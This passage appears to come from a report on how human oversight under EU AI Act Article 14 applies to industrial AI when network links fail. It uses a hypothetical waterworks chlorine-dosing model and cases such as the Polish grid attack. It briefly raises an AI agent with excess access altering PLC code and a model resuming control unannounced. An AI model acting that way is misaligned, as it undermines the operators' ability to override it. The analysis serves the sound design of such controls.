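It can be more dangerous when a connection returns than when it is lost. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Recent High Potential Incidents* (2023) describes an incident in which autonomous dump trucks lost communications in one area of a mine. An excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. While the operator was on the way back, the connection returned and a waiting truck began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator couldn't move the boom out of the way in time, and the collision damaged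 it, though nobody was hurt. The inspectorate asks mines whether an alarm sounds before such a restart and whether anyone first confirms contact with the people in the area. Yates treats the case as one of industrial AI, though the inspectorate refers only to autonomous equipment.

Other sites can lose their connection without harm. On 29 December 2025, attackers cut at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms off from the companies that run the local grids. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national cyber security team, the grid companies lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. The grid stayed stable, and analyses suggested it would have done so even if all 30 had stopped. CERT Polska mentions no AI in the farms' controls, but if a cloud-based AI model had been advising them, losing it that day would not have required an urgent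 manual takeover.

The argument for an offline override therefore doesn't hold if the AI stops when the network goes down and a safe local controller takes over. Suppose the waterworks PLC discards the model's dose after two minutes without an update, then doses by its own rule. There is then no AI output to override. Yates likewise has no complaint about AI that optimises a process within limits that the PLC's safety interlocks enforce. If the PLC's rule later gives the wrong dose, the operator needs a way to correct it, but Article 14 doesn't govern an ordinary control rule.

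A provider that relies on this answer has to make sure that the PLC detects the lost connection. A gateway computer in the plant might keep repeating the last value it received, which would look the same as a model sending a constant output. The provider also has to stop the model from resuming control unannounced, as the truck did.

### Overrides that depend on the network

An override sent over a failed network won't arrive, and it can be hard to see that an override depends on a network. The Eight Sleep beds had buttons for changing the temperature without a phone, but *AWS outage reminds us why $2,449 Internet-dependent beds are a bad idea* reports that the buttons needed an internet connection. One owner woke up too hot and kept tapping the bed to no effect. A red button on the control room wall could have the same flaw if it only sends a request to the provider's server.

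The provider could offer a second link instead of a local control. If each link fails 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, both will be down for

0.001 × 0.001 × 31,536,000 seconds = about 32 seconds a year,

which few waterworks would notice. The trouble is the word "independent". Two links to the same cloud service are no better than one when the service itself fails, as it did in October 2025. The grid connection points of the Polish farms typically have a primary and a backup link, but the attack damaged the controllers at the site's end, so a spare link made no difference.

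Operators could not rely on their remote controls during the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid. Attackers disconnected substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* dates the outages to 23 December 2015. According to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, substation staff had to switch from automatic to manual mode and restore the substations by hand. E-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the electricity industry, and SANS, a security training institute, put the outage at several hours. The case did not involve AI, but it supports an override that does not use the network at all, because an operator under attack may have a working link and no reason to trust it.

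A local override can also fail. On the day of the attack on the wind and solar farms, attackers disabled the controllers inside a Polish heat and power plant. At some of the farms, they also destroyed the computers that served as local operator screens. An override that runs through the plant's PLC and HMI will still work if a cable breaks, but it may not work after an attack of that kind.

### Whether an offline override is proportionate

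A provider can rightly argue that, for some systems, an offline override is more than "appropriate and proportionate" oversight requires. Teichmann would adjust human oversight, like the Act's other requirements, to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. A high-risk system whose last output stays harmless for days hardly needs a separate local control for an outage of a few hours.

One way to apply this is to compare how long the process stays safe on the AI's last output with how long the connection could plausibly be down. If the process stays safe for comfortably longer, the operator can wait for the connection to return. In the waterworks, a dose held from the middle of the night may be wrong by morning, and outages can last 12 hours. The possible harm is illness across a town, while an offline override requires a selector switch, some PLC code and a few hours of training, plus new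 controllers if the plant is old enough to need them.

Eight Sleep's response suggests that providing a local control that works offline is often a matter of priorities. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) reports that the company began shipping an "outage mode" the day after the failure. A utility would need longer, because changing the software of a waterworks takes far more testing than changing that of a mattress. But a provider that can build the local control before the sale would struggle to argue that it is technically unfeasible.

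### Automatic fail-safes, and sites with nobody there

An automatic fail-safe reacts faster than a person and works even if the operator is asleep, so it is often the better protection against a lost connection. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation, which they consider suitable where people are physically too slow to act, provided the design and its safeguards make it safe. But they think neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough for critical infrastructure. AI can fail when events go beyond what its designers assumed, and people under stress take in less information and make worse judgments.

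A fail-safe can replace the offline override if it removes the AI from control and leaves the process safe, because a person then has nothing to override. If it only limits the AI, a person still needs some power over it. For example, the warehouse robot might slow to walking pace when the Wi-Fi fails but keep choosing its own route. The lower speed makes an injury less likely, but a worker who sees the robot heading for an open loading dock that its cameras have missed still needs a button on the robot itself to stop it.

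Many industrial sites have nobody there to press a button. CERT Polska describes the substations at wind and solar farms as typically unmanned and remotely managed. At such a site, a local panel helps only if someone can reach it before harm occurs. If an unmanned chlorination station is 40 minutes' drive from the depot and the treated water stays in a tank for 90 minutes, a technician could get there in time, assuming someone notices the failure quickly and the roads are clear. If the water reaches the first houses in 20 minutes, neither the panel nor the remote override would be enough to prevent the harm.

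The provider then has to make the AI give up control when it loses contact with the person who oversees it. The provider should exclude from the system's intended purpose any plant that can't run safely without the AI, the link or a person nearby. The Australian Signals Directorate concedes that complete physical isolation may not be feasible at each of an operator's dispersed sites, but this security advice doesn't exempt a provider from Article 14.

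### The duty that survives

The argument supports a limited duty under Article 14, not a requirement for offline manual takeover in every high-risk AI system. If an AI's output could still harm people during a foreseeable loss of connection, someone who can act in time must be able to reject or replace that output, or stop the system safely, without using the connection. The provider can avoid the need for this by making the output lapse automatically and leaving the process under safe local control. No court has ruled on this reading, since nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet.

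Even this duty concerns control over the AI, so the provider would have to let the waterworks operator shut out the model and switch to the PLC's rule, but wouldn't have to make it possible to run the whole works by hand. The duty would extend to full manual operation only if the process had no safe fallback controller and couldn't safely stop, for example because the town's reservoir was too small.

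### Firmer rules on lost connections

The Machinery Regulation is much more explicit. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a machine must not create a hazardous situation when its power supply or network connection is interrupted or restored. It must not start unexpectedly or fail to stop after receiving a stop command, and its protective devices must stay effective or stop the machine. A failed wireless control link must not create a hazard either. These rules will apply to new machines in the EU from January 2027, so the maker of a truck like the one in Queensland would have to account for what happens when communications return.

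Under the regulation, a remote-controlled mobile machine must stop automatically and immediately if its driver loses control, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. An autonomous mobile machine must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function, which lets a remote person receive alerts and send a few commands, is active. The warehouse robot would therefore probably have to stop soon after losing the Wi-Fi that its supervisor relies on. Its maker could argue that a short gap is acceptable because "active" means switched on and the regulation defines this supervision as "non permanent". An hour-long gap would be much harder to defend.

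Most of these rules determine what the machine does by itself, but the emergency stop gives a person control and must be "available and operational at all times". A stop button that needs Wi-Fi doesn't meet that standard on a fixed machine such as a robot arm. However, the regulation's section on stopping doesn't apply to the travel of mobile machines, where the warehouse robot's maker would most need a clear rule. The regulation is also written for people exposed to the machine. It could protect a worker beside the chlorine pump, but it probably doesn't cover a family drinking the water five kilometres away.

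Article 15 of the AI Act is the better rule for the chlorine model. The text on the European Commission's page requires resilience to faults in the system and in "the environment in which the system operates", and a broken internet link fits that description well. It mentions fail-safe plans as only one option. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, so a provider can't be sure how much resilience is enough. A provider could probably satisfy Article 15 with a good automatic fallback and no human override.

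### Keeping the service running

The utility has duties of its own if its government has identified it as a critical entity. The directive on the resilience of critical entities (European Union, 2022) requires it to take measures to respond to incidents, limit their consequences and resume the essential service, and to consider business continuity measures. In July 2026, a communication in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) encouraged critical entities to go beyond protecting infrastructure and ensure that the service continues. The duties under the directive apply regardless of whether an AI system is high-risk or whether AI caused the interruption. They don't prescribe manual operation, so a utility could rely on a backup supply instead.

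Manual operation is still a common choice, and CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* advises operators to practise it and maintain the ability. On 19 March 2019, a cyber-attack hit the global organisation of the aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Hydro's account of the attack, *2019*, reports that four of its five business areas produced at close to normal levels, using labour-intensive workarounds and manual procedures. In an update during the recovery, Hydro reported no safety incidents as a result of the attack.

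The fifth area, which makes extruded aluminium parts, did much worse, with output falling by 50% (Claims Journal, 2019). By early April, three of its units were running at around 90% on average and the fourth at around 75%. The company's preliminary estimate was that the first week cost at least 300 million Norwegian crowns, about $35 million. AI played no reported part, but the difference between the business areas suggests that some parts of a company may be less able than others to fall back on manual work.

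The Polish heat and power plant had a harder problem because it also lost its local controllers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down at about 7 a.m. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 people, and CERT Polska mentions no AI in its controls. Operators began recovery at about 7.30, reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity. To recover in the same way, a waterworks would need a copy of its PLC's dosing rule on site and someone on the night shift who knows how to load it.

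## What an offline takeover path consists of

If the internet link to the hypothetical waterworks fails at 2 a.m., the night operator must be able to shut out the dosing model, find out how much chlorine is in the water, and operate the chlorine pump without the internet or a password check at head office. An offline takeover path includes everything from the instrument the operator reads to the pump, and one missing part can make the rest useless.

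Little of the equipment is new. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Unattended water treatment plant operation* (2010) requires a manual override of all operations and functions at plants that run unattended and treat water for acute contaminants. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), written by officials from ten US states and Ontario, contain a similar provision for automated plants that treat river or lake water. A 2022 edition replaced them, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*. Neither document binds a European utility, but a provider would struggle to call a manual override disproportionate for AI when American regulators were asking for one with ordinary automation more than a decade ago.

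### From the reading to the pump

The operator first needs measurements that don't pass through the AI. The chlorine analyser should send its signal to the PLC over its own wire and show the same reading on its casing, and the operator should have a hand-held test kit in case the analyser is wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI outputs against alternatives such as temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, most of which still work with the network down. The operator also needs the water flow rate to calculate the dose.

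The HMI in a control room is often a display for software on a server, which may be in another building. A small panel cabled directly to the PLC keeps working when that server is unreachable. The panel should show the age of each reading so that operators can tell whether an unchanging value is still being updated.

A selector switch then removes the AI's authority, and engineers can build it in two ways. A logical switch signals the PLC, whose program then ignores the model's commands and uses the operator's dose or its own rule. A physical switch breaks the connection that carries those commands. The logical version is cheap, and the model still receives readings, so the operator can later compare its proposals with the live settings. But it relies on PLC code that an attacker, or an AI agent with too much access, might change.

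The physical switch avoids that weakness but may also cut off the outgoing readings. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a remedy called a data diode, a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction. A plant can keep sending readings out through the diode while blocking everything coming in. The waterworks could use the logical switch on ordinary nights and the physical one when it suspects an attack. With either switch, the wiring should let the model write only while a circuit is closed, so that a broken wire shuts the model out.

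Offline takeover also depends on the pump being able to run. A US state rule reproduced by Justia (2022) requires waterworks to have standby chlorination equipment of sufficient capacity. A valve moved by compressed air needs a stored air supply or a handwheel.

The Wisconsin rule and the Great Lakes standards both call for a backup battery for the control system. If the PLC, panel and analyser together draw 150 watts and the chlorine pump draws 50, a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run them for 10 hours. It wouldn't run the main water pumps, which need a generator. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) adds that nobody should be able to control generators and backup supplies from a less critical network. Otherwise, an intruder in the billing office's computers could switch off the power that the takeover depends on.

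### Sign-in, instructions and records

In many companies, one central server checks everybody's password. If a waterworks disconnects from the company network, an operator whose session has expired may be unable to sign in to the HMI. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to remove such dependencies, including those on digital certificates, time signals and the services that computers use to find each other.

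Certificates are easy to overlook because they cause no trouble until they expire. If the panel needs one to communicate with the PLC, and it expires in the sixth week of an isolation, the panel may stop working. An isolation could plausibly last that long. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target of three months' isolation while keeping critical services running, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that the American programme plans for weeks or months.

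The waterworks therefore needs accounts stored on site. It might also keep a "break-glass" account, which bypasses the usual security controls in an emergency. NCSC wants any attempt to use such an account to set off the most serious alarm in the organisation's security centre. An isolated plant can't send that alarm out, so the panel has to sound and store it on site. Shutting out the AI shouldn't need a special account, since a selector switch inside a locked control room works without a password.

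Instructions should be kept on paper as well as on a local computer. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a secure hard copy of the isolation plan, and under the Great Lakes standards the operations manual must cover power and communications failures. At the waterworks, the most useful instructions would probably be a card beside the chlorine pump explaining how to set it by hand.

The provider's cloud can't log what happens during the outage, so the PLC and panel have to record who turned the switch, which dose the operator entered and what the model last sent. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from people and other machines. Storage is rarely a problem with modern equipment, since one 200-byte record a minute for 90 days takes about 26 megabytes.

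Clocks are more troublesome, because a PLC clock that drifts by 2 seconds a day without a time signal is 3 minutes out after 90 days. If someone merges the logs by time, an operator's correction could appear before the AI command it corrected. Each device should therefore number its records in order, and staff should note each clock's error when the connection returns. The merged log can then show the corrected times beside the original ones. Staff who carry logs out on a USB stick during the isolation also need to be careful about what comes back in on it, because the computer that scans the sticks may have missed updates.

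### Three depths of disconnection

How much of the chain is left depends on what has failed. Each column in the table adds a loss to those in the column before it.

| What the operator needs | Internet lost | Plant network also lost | PLC also lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | All plant instruments | Instruments wired to the PLC | Gauges, the analyser's own display, test kit |
| Screen | Control-room HMI | Panel cabled to the PLC | None |
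| A way to shut out the AI | HMI or selector switch | Selector switch or panel | Hand switch at the pump |
| Control of the dose | PLC | PLC | Hand switch, pump dial and hand valves |
| Sign-in | Accounts stored on site | Accounts stored in the panel | Keys |
| Instructions | Plant server or paper | Paper | Paper |
| Records | Plant server | PLC and panel memory | Notebook |

Losing the internet costs the waterworks its cloud model and not much else, provided that the HMI and the accounts are on site.

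Losing the plant network is a bigger problem for human oversight. It cuts off a model in the cloud or on a plant server, but a model that runs inside the PLC, or on a small computer cabled to it, keeps setting the dose while the control room can neither see nor correct it. Someone then has to walk to the PLC to take over, so the model's provider should specify a panel or switch beside it, even if the control room already has an excellent override.

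Once the PLC fails, an AI that works through it can't command anything, so Article 14 adds few requirements, though the utility still has to keep the water safe. An AI that sends speed commands directly to the pump's motor drive over a network can still control the pump, so the hand switch has to block those commands too.

Taking over at this depth means going to the pump and turning a switch marked "hand", "off" and "auto". In "auto", the pump follows the PLC, whereas in "hand" it runs at the rate on its own dial. Suppose the flow meter on the pipe shows 400 cubic metres an hour and the operator wants 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, which is the same as 1 gram per cubic metre. The pump must deliver

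400 × 1 = 400 grams of chlorine an hour.

If each litre of solution contains 100 grams of chlorine, the operator sets the dial to 4 litres an hour. The operator then checks the water with the test kit and repeats the calculation whenever the flow changes.

The "hand" position also bypasses the PLC's limits on the dose, so if an operator mistakenly set the pump to 40 litres an hour instead of 4, the excess would go straight into the water. Engineers should wire the safety instrumented system's cut-off between the switch and the motor, so that turning the switch can't bypass it.

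A utility that disconnects on purpose because it fears an attack can prepare for each depth of disconnection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a fictitious power company that disconnects in five steps. It first cuts remote workers' access, then remote access from its own premises, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. Before cutting the cloud link, the waterworks could have the operator move dosing to the PLC's rule and watch it for an hour, so that the takeover happens while the provider's engineers are still reachable.

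### How a watchdog works

In an unplanned outage, the PLC has to detect that the model has gone. A watchdog is a timer that the AI's messages keep resetting. In the waterworks, where the model sends settings every 60 seconds, it could work like this:

1. The PLC sends the model its latest readings, along with a number that goes up by one each time.
2. The model returns a new dose together with the same number.
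3. The PLC checks that the number is new and resets the timer to zero.
4. If the timer reaches 130 seconds, the PLC stops accepting the model's settings, sounds an alarm and starts the response that the engineers chose in advance.
5. If the messages resume, the panel shows that the model is available again, but the PLC keeps it shut out until the operator readmits it.

The 130-second timeout tolerates one lost message but not two in a row. A 61-second timeout would expire at every missed update, which could cause hundreds of alarms a year even on a good satellite link, and operators would soon start ignoring them. A much longer timeout would keep an old dose in force longer than necessary.

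Checking the returned number reveals when a gateway computer is just repeating the last message it received, because a repeated message carries an old number. The timer has to run in the PLC because a timer on the provider's server would fail along with the link it was supposed to monitor.

A watchdog only detects missing or stale messages, so a model that sends a badly wrong dose on time will keep resetting the timer. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to set performance or safety thresholds and return to non-AI control when an AI's outputs fall below them. This catches some of these errors, but the operator has to catch the rest.

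### When holding the last dose is safe

After the timeout, the PLC can hold the last value, move to a preset value or hand over to a fallback controller. To compare them, suppose the chlorine pump was delivering 320 grams an hour into 400 cubic metres of water when the link failed. That is a dose of 0.8 milligrams per litre. Clear river water uses up 0.2 of it, which leaves 0.6, and the works wants at least 0.5 when the water leaves the tank. At 6 a.m. the town wakes up and the PLC raises the flow to 500 cubic metres an hour. If heavy rain has muddied the river, the water uses up 0.5 instead of 0.2. (All these figures are illustrative, and real chlorine consumption also varies with temperature, time and the dose itself.)

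The table gives the chlorine left in the water, in milligrams per litre.

| Response after the timeout | 2 a.m., clear river | 6 a.m., clear river | 6 a.m., muddy river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the pump at 320 g an hour | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Hold the dose at 0.8 mg per litre | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Move to a preset dose of 1.2 mg per litre | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Fallback controller with a target of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

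"Hold the last value" can mean two different things, and the provider's instructions need to specify which. Holding the pump's rate is safe all night if nothing changes, but the morning flow dilutes the chlorine. In clear water, the dose must be at least 0.7 to leave 0.5, so the held rate is enough only up to

320 ÷ 0.7 = 457 cubic metres an hour,

a rise of about 14%. Holding the dose, so that the PLC speeds up the chlorine pump as the flow rises, survives the morning but not the mud. Under-dosed water that enters the 600-cubic-metre tank at 6 a.m. leaves it around 7.12, if the water moves through in order, so somebody has a little over an hour to notice.

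Holding also preserves any mistake in the last message. If the model was already failing when the link dropped, the PLC may keep applying a bad dose for hours. The PLC should at least check the held value against its limits and the past hour's average.

The engineers chose the preset dose for muddy water, so it keeps enough chlorine in the water in all three conditions. It also causes a stronger taste, more chemical by-products and some waste, which are tolerable for a night but not for three months. In other processes, such as feeding an overheating reactor, the sensible preset is zero.

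The fallback controller is the best option in theory. It uses an analyser to measure the chlorine a few minutes downstream of the pump and adjusts the dose to reach its target, starting from the pump's current rate so that the changeover causes no jump. But if dirt makes the analyser read too low, the controller keeps raising the dose until it reaches the PLC's limit. The waterworks should therefore hold the dose only while the watchdog is counting, hand over to the fallback controller at 130 seconds, and use the preset dose if the analyser's readings become implausible. This fits the advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC that any process run with AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control.

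### One fault that disables both

An override is worth little if the fault that upsets the AI also disables the override. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose the AI is faulty 1% of the time and the override is out of action 1% of the time. If the two have nothing to do with each other, they coincide for

0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours = about 53 minutes a year.

If a tenth of the faults affect both the control system and the override, those shared faults alone last 0.1 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours, or nearly 9 hours a year. Making the override itself more reliable hardly reduces that time, so the utility has to remove what the two have in common.

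Some shared parts are easy to find. The dosing model and the HMI might run as separate programs on the same physical server, or use the same network switch. The Australian Signals Directorate counts a plant's network as physically separate only if it shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks. It considers using software settings to divide a shared network minimally effective and suitable only as an interim measure. Sharma and Pursiainen note that infrastructure failures often spread through electricity and communications, so the power supply and the phone line are worth checking first.

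If the model, the fallback controller and the operator all rely on one dirty analyser, all three will make the same mistake. A second analyser or the test kit provides a separate reading that can reveal the error. Unlike a hand valve, which has no software to attack, a second identical PLC gives little protection against an attack that exploits a software flaw, as the disabled controllers at the Polish heat and power plant suggest.

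The operator's control path cannot be completely separate from the AI's, because both use the same chlorine pump and usually the same PLC. The shared parts must therefore be designed to fail safely. For example, if the PLC stops, a spring-loaded valve can close the treatment works' outlet while the town draws water from the reservoir.

The Eight Sleep beds did not separate the owners' controls from the algorithm, because both relied on the same cloud service. The company added an outage mode that lets the phone app reach the bed over Bluetooth. According to BNN Bloomberg, this mode can switch the bed on or off, change the temperature and flatten the base. It works without the cloud but still requires the phone, so it does not help an owner whose phone battery is dead.

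That is probably good enough for a bed, because the owner can always unplug it and the worst result is a cold night or an uncomfortable position. A waterworks doesn't have that option, because cutting the power would also stop the disinfection. A utility that replaced its panel with an app on a tablet would add a battery, a sign-in and a software update to a takeover path that should have as few parts as possible.

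### What local control costs

Every local control gives an intruder or a careless visitor another way to interfere. Someone who gets into the pump room can turn up the chlorine by hand without defeating any network security. The waterworks can lock the cabinet, fit an alarm to the door and change the panel's factory password, but the operator must still be able to open the cabinet quickly. The Wisconsin rule requires alarms for intrusion and for chemical feed above or below the desired range. The feed alarm is particularly useful because it works whether an intruder, a tired operator or the AI caused the problem.

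Manual equipment also deteriorates when nobody uses it. Hand valves seize, switch contacts corrode, batteries lose capacity, and the card beside the pump goes out of date when the utility buys a stronger chlorine solution. The fallback controller also needs attention, because a rule that engineers tuned for the river in October may work poorly in January, and nobody will find out while the AI is doing the dosing. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff can lose manual skills through disuse too.

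The Australian Signals Directorate expects utilities to compete for the same vendors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis, and NCSC advises them to plan for suppliers having to come to the site because remote support is cut off. Spare parts and tested copies of the PLC program reduce dependence on outside help, but they cost money and have to be kept current.

At an unattended site, travel time may be the biggest obstacle to manual takeover. Wisconsin allows remote operation only where the system stores enough water to give people time to respond to a problem and fix it. The Great Lakes standards require a certified operator on standby within a reasonable response time, automatic shutdown on every major alarm and no automatic restart. At 500 cubic metres an hour, the invented town's reservoir of 2,400 cubic metres lasts 4 hours and 48 minutes after a shutdown. A technician might need 40 minutes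 to drive there and an hour to find the fault, and freshly dosed water might then take 90 minutes to pass through the tank, for a total of 3 hours and 10 minutes. If a storm closes the road for two hours, the town runs out of water before the works can supply it again. A utility with such a site needs a larger reservoir, or somebody stationed nearby when the forecast is bad.

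## Whether people can take over in time

A technician who drives to an unattended waterworks may arrive after the reservoir has run dry. An operator in the control room can also act too late if working out what is wrong takes longer than the process allows. Article 14 sets no response time, so for now the deadline has to be based on the process. The draft European standard on AI trustworthiness does have a clause on reaction time.

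### The time budget

Engineers call this deadline the process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't act. A manual takeover prevents the harm only if all its steps fit into that period:

time to notice + diagnose + reach the control + act + time for the process to respond < process safety time

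To estimate how long an operator has, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide the distance between the alarm and the danger by the speed at which the process moves:

time available = (dangerous value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

They measure time from the alarm, whereas EEMUA's definition starts at the failure, which may happen some time earlier. The table also starts at the failure, and all its figures are illustrative.

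| Step | Chlorine dose too low | Pressure rising in a small gas vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 min | 30 s |
| Diagnose | 15 min | 60 s |
| Reach the control | 5 min | 5 s |
| Act | 2 min | 5 s |
| Process responds | 3 min | 10 s |
| **Total** | **35 min** | **110 s** |
| **Process safety time** | **72 min** | **80 s** |

In the first case, the waterworks model cuts the chlorine dose at 6 a.m. At 500 cubic metres an hour, the under-dosed water takes 72 minutes to pass through the 600-cubic-metre tank. The operator hears the analyser's alarm, confirms the reading with a test kit and closes the outlet valve. The valve takes three minutes to close, and the whole response leaves 37 minutes to spare.

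In the second, an AI model holds the inlet valve of a gas vessel too far open. The pressure climbs from 8 bar at 0.05 bar per second, sets off an alarm at 9 bar and becomes dangerous at 12 bar, 80 seconds after the fault. The operator is half a minute too late, and an alarm at the moment of the fault would save only 20 seconds.

The formula assumes a steady rate, but some processes speed up. The overheating reactor described earlier took about 15 minutes to warm by 10 degrees. At that rate it would take 45 minutes to warm by 30 degrees, but because the reaction accelerates, it takes about 26. Akintoye and Harrow therefore check their estimates against a dynamic simulation of the plant.

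The time budget also depends on where the operator is. The staffing method in HSE (2001) includes checks on the longest the control room operator is ever away, whether an unrecoverable situation could develop in that time, and what happens if the operator falls over on the way. In the waterworks, a lone operator on a 45-minute round without a pager would need 80 minutes in total, so the case that fitted the time available no longer would.

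### When nobody can be fast enough

Akintoye and Harrow cite the 2007 edition of EEMUA's alarm guide, which recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. They simulated three faults in a column that recovers xylene, a petrochemical: an overheated compressor outlet, a rise in column pressure and a fall in liquid level. In all three, the plant reached its limit well before the minimum response time had passed, so they concluded that an alarm would not be an effective layer of protection.

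People can often act faster than that. But an operator may be dealing with something else when the alarm sounds, and a plant that relies on the response has to allow for this. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* accepts that a person's response to an alarm can be part of a safety function, even one that reduces a risk more than tenfold. It calls for more documentation, training, maintenance and testing for such alarms than for ordinary ones.

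The gas vessel needs an automatic trip that doesn't depend on the AI, and someone has to check that the trip is fast enough. In a worked example in the *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of PTQ, a refining magazine, an automatic trip takes an estimated 15 to 60 seconds to respond. The gas vessel reaches the danger point 60 seconds after its alarm, so a trip at the slow end of that range would be too late if it started at the alarm pressure.

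Engineers can also slow the process down. If the PLC limits the inlet valve so that the pressure can't rise faster than 0.01 bar per second, the vessel takes 400 seconds to become dangerous. The alarm then sounds after 100 seconds, and the operator finishes taking over after 190. That is soon enough, but the plant responds more slowly to changes in demand. Five minutes from alarm to danger is still far below the recommended minimum, so the vessel should keep its trip.

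An override is still useful in such a system. It can't stop the fastest fault, but the operator could use it when the same model lets the pressure drift over an afternoon or keeps requesting gas that the plant doesn't need. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives the provider room to rely on the trip for the fast risk, but it is a poor reason to remove the operator's control over everything else. If neither a trip nor a slower process can make the fast risk acceptable, the AI shouldn't have the task.

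### Minutes to switch to manual

The best recent measurements for plants come from *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), in which 48 volunteers, mostly students, ran a formaldehyde plant in a simulated control room. Twenty-five had an AI adviser that detected faults, warned of the consequences and listed recovery steps. The other 23 worked without it. When a fault disabled part of the ordinary automatic control, participants had to switch equipment to manual and set it themselves. The table gives the average time before they made the switch.

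| Fault | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 s | 107 s |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s |
| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | 190 s | 117 s |

The last difference was not statistically significant. In the simplest scenario, people without AI advice needed more than 270 seconds to take the first step and 339 seconds to finish adjusting the valve. People with advice finished in 259 seconds, but that difference was not significant either.

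A time budget has to allow for slow operators working in bad conditions, so relying on these averages can mislead. The 107-second mean had a standard deviation of 131 seconds, so some participants took far longer. If a designer allowed three minutes for this step, a fair number of operators would probably not finish in time.

Participants with AI advice showed less awareness of the state of the plant when the researchers interrupted them with questions about it, although a questionnaire after each scenario found no difference. If the adviser runs in the cloud and the connection fails, the operator loses the advice that made the response faster and may know less about the plant than someone who never had an adviser. The experiment didn't test that situation, or what happens when the advice is wrong.

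*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 92 participants in four groups, with usable data from 87. It compares the AI group with people who had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI, which is a fairer test of what the AI adds. The AI sped up responses to the two simpler faults. In the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did no better on any other measure.

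*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result. Averaged across the scenarios, overall performance was higher without the AI, and the recovery rate was about the same. The authors, simulator and group sizes overlap so much that the three papers appear to describe one experiment. They therefore don't confirm one another, and the benefit of AI advice depends on which measure is used. The gain in speed on simple faults is the firmest result.

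Using students as participants is a weakness of the study. The NRC had the same problem in its research on nuclear control rooms, and followed three large experiments on novices with a fourth on formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Nobody appears to have run a similar follow-up with experienced operators for the formaldehyde plant. They would probably recognise a fault more quickly, though they might also have relied on automation for longer.

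### Why drivers look faster

Takeover times measured in automated driving are much shorter. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between the car's request and the driver's response. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

Drivers who take over quickly do so partly because the situation is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took back control when they felt ready, and the slowest needed about 26 seconds. Drivers may also not drive well as soon as they take the wheel. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that they needed around 40 seconds to steady their steering.

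Plant designers can't use the 2.7-second takeover time from the driving experiments. A driver can see the road, and most drivers have steered a car recently, whereas a waterworks operator sees numbers that may have several explanations and has to choose one before acting. The car in these experiments also alerts the driver to take over, but a dosing model that is confidently wrong gives no alert. The delay between taking control and having the process under control does apply to plants, and in a slow process it can last hours.

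### Too many alarms

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, alarms then arrived at an estimated rate of more than one every two to three seconds. Liquid built up unnoticed in a vessel until it overflowed, and an explosion followed. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to notice, diagnose and act on them.

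HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that the alarm barrage lasted five hours, so the operators had time, but they lacked usable information. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that the control system showed a shut valve as open and that the screens gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. A long process safety time is therefore not enough if the operator spends it clearing alarms.

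A lost connection could itself cause an alarm flood, because every device that expects data from the cloud or the plant server may raise an alarm at once. The message that the AI has stopped could be 30th in the list. The waterworks should group these alarms into one that names the failed link, and put the chlorine reading above it.

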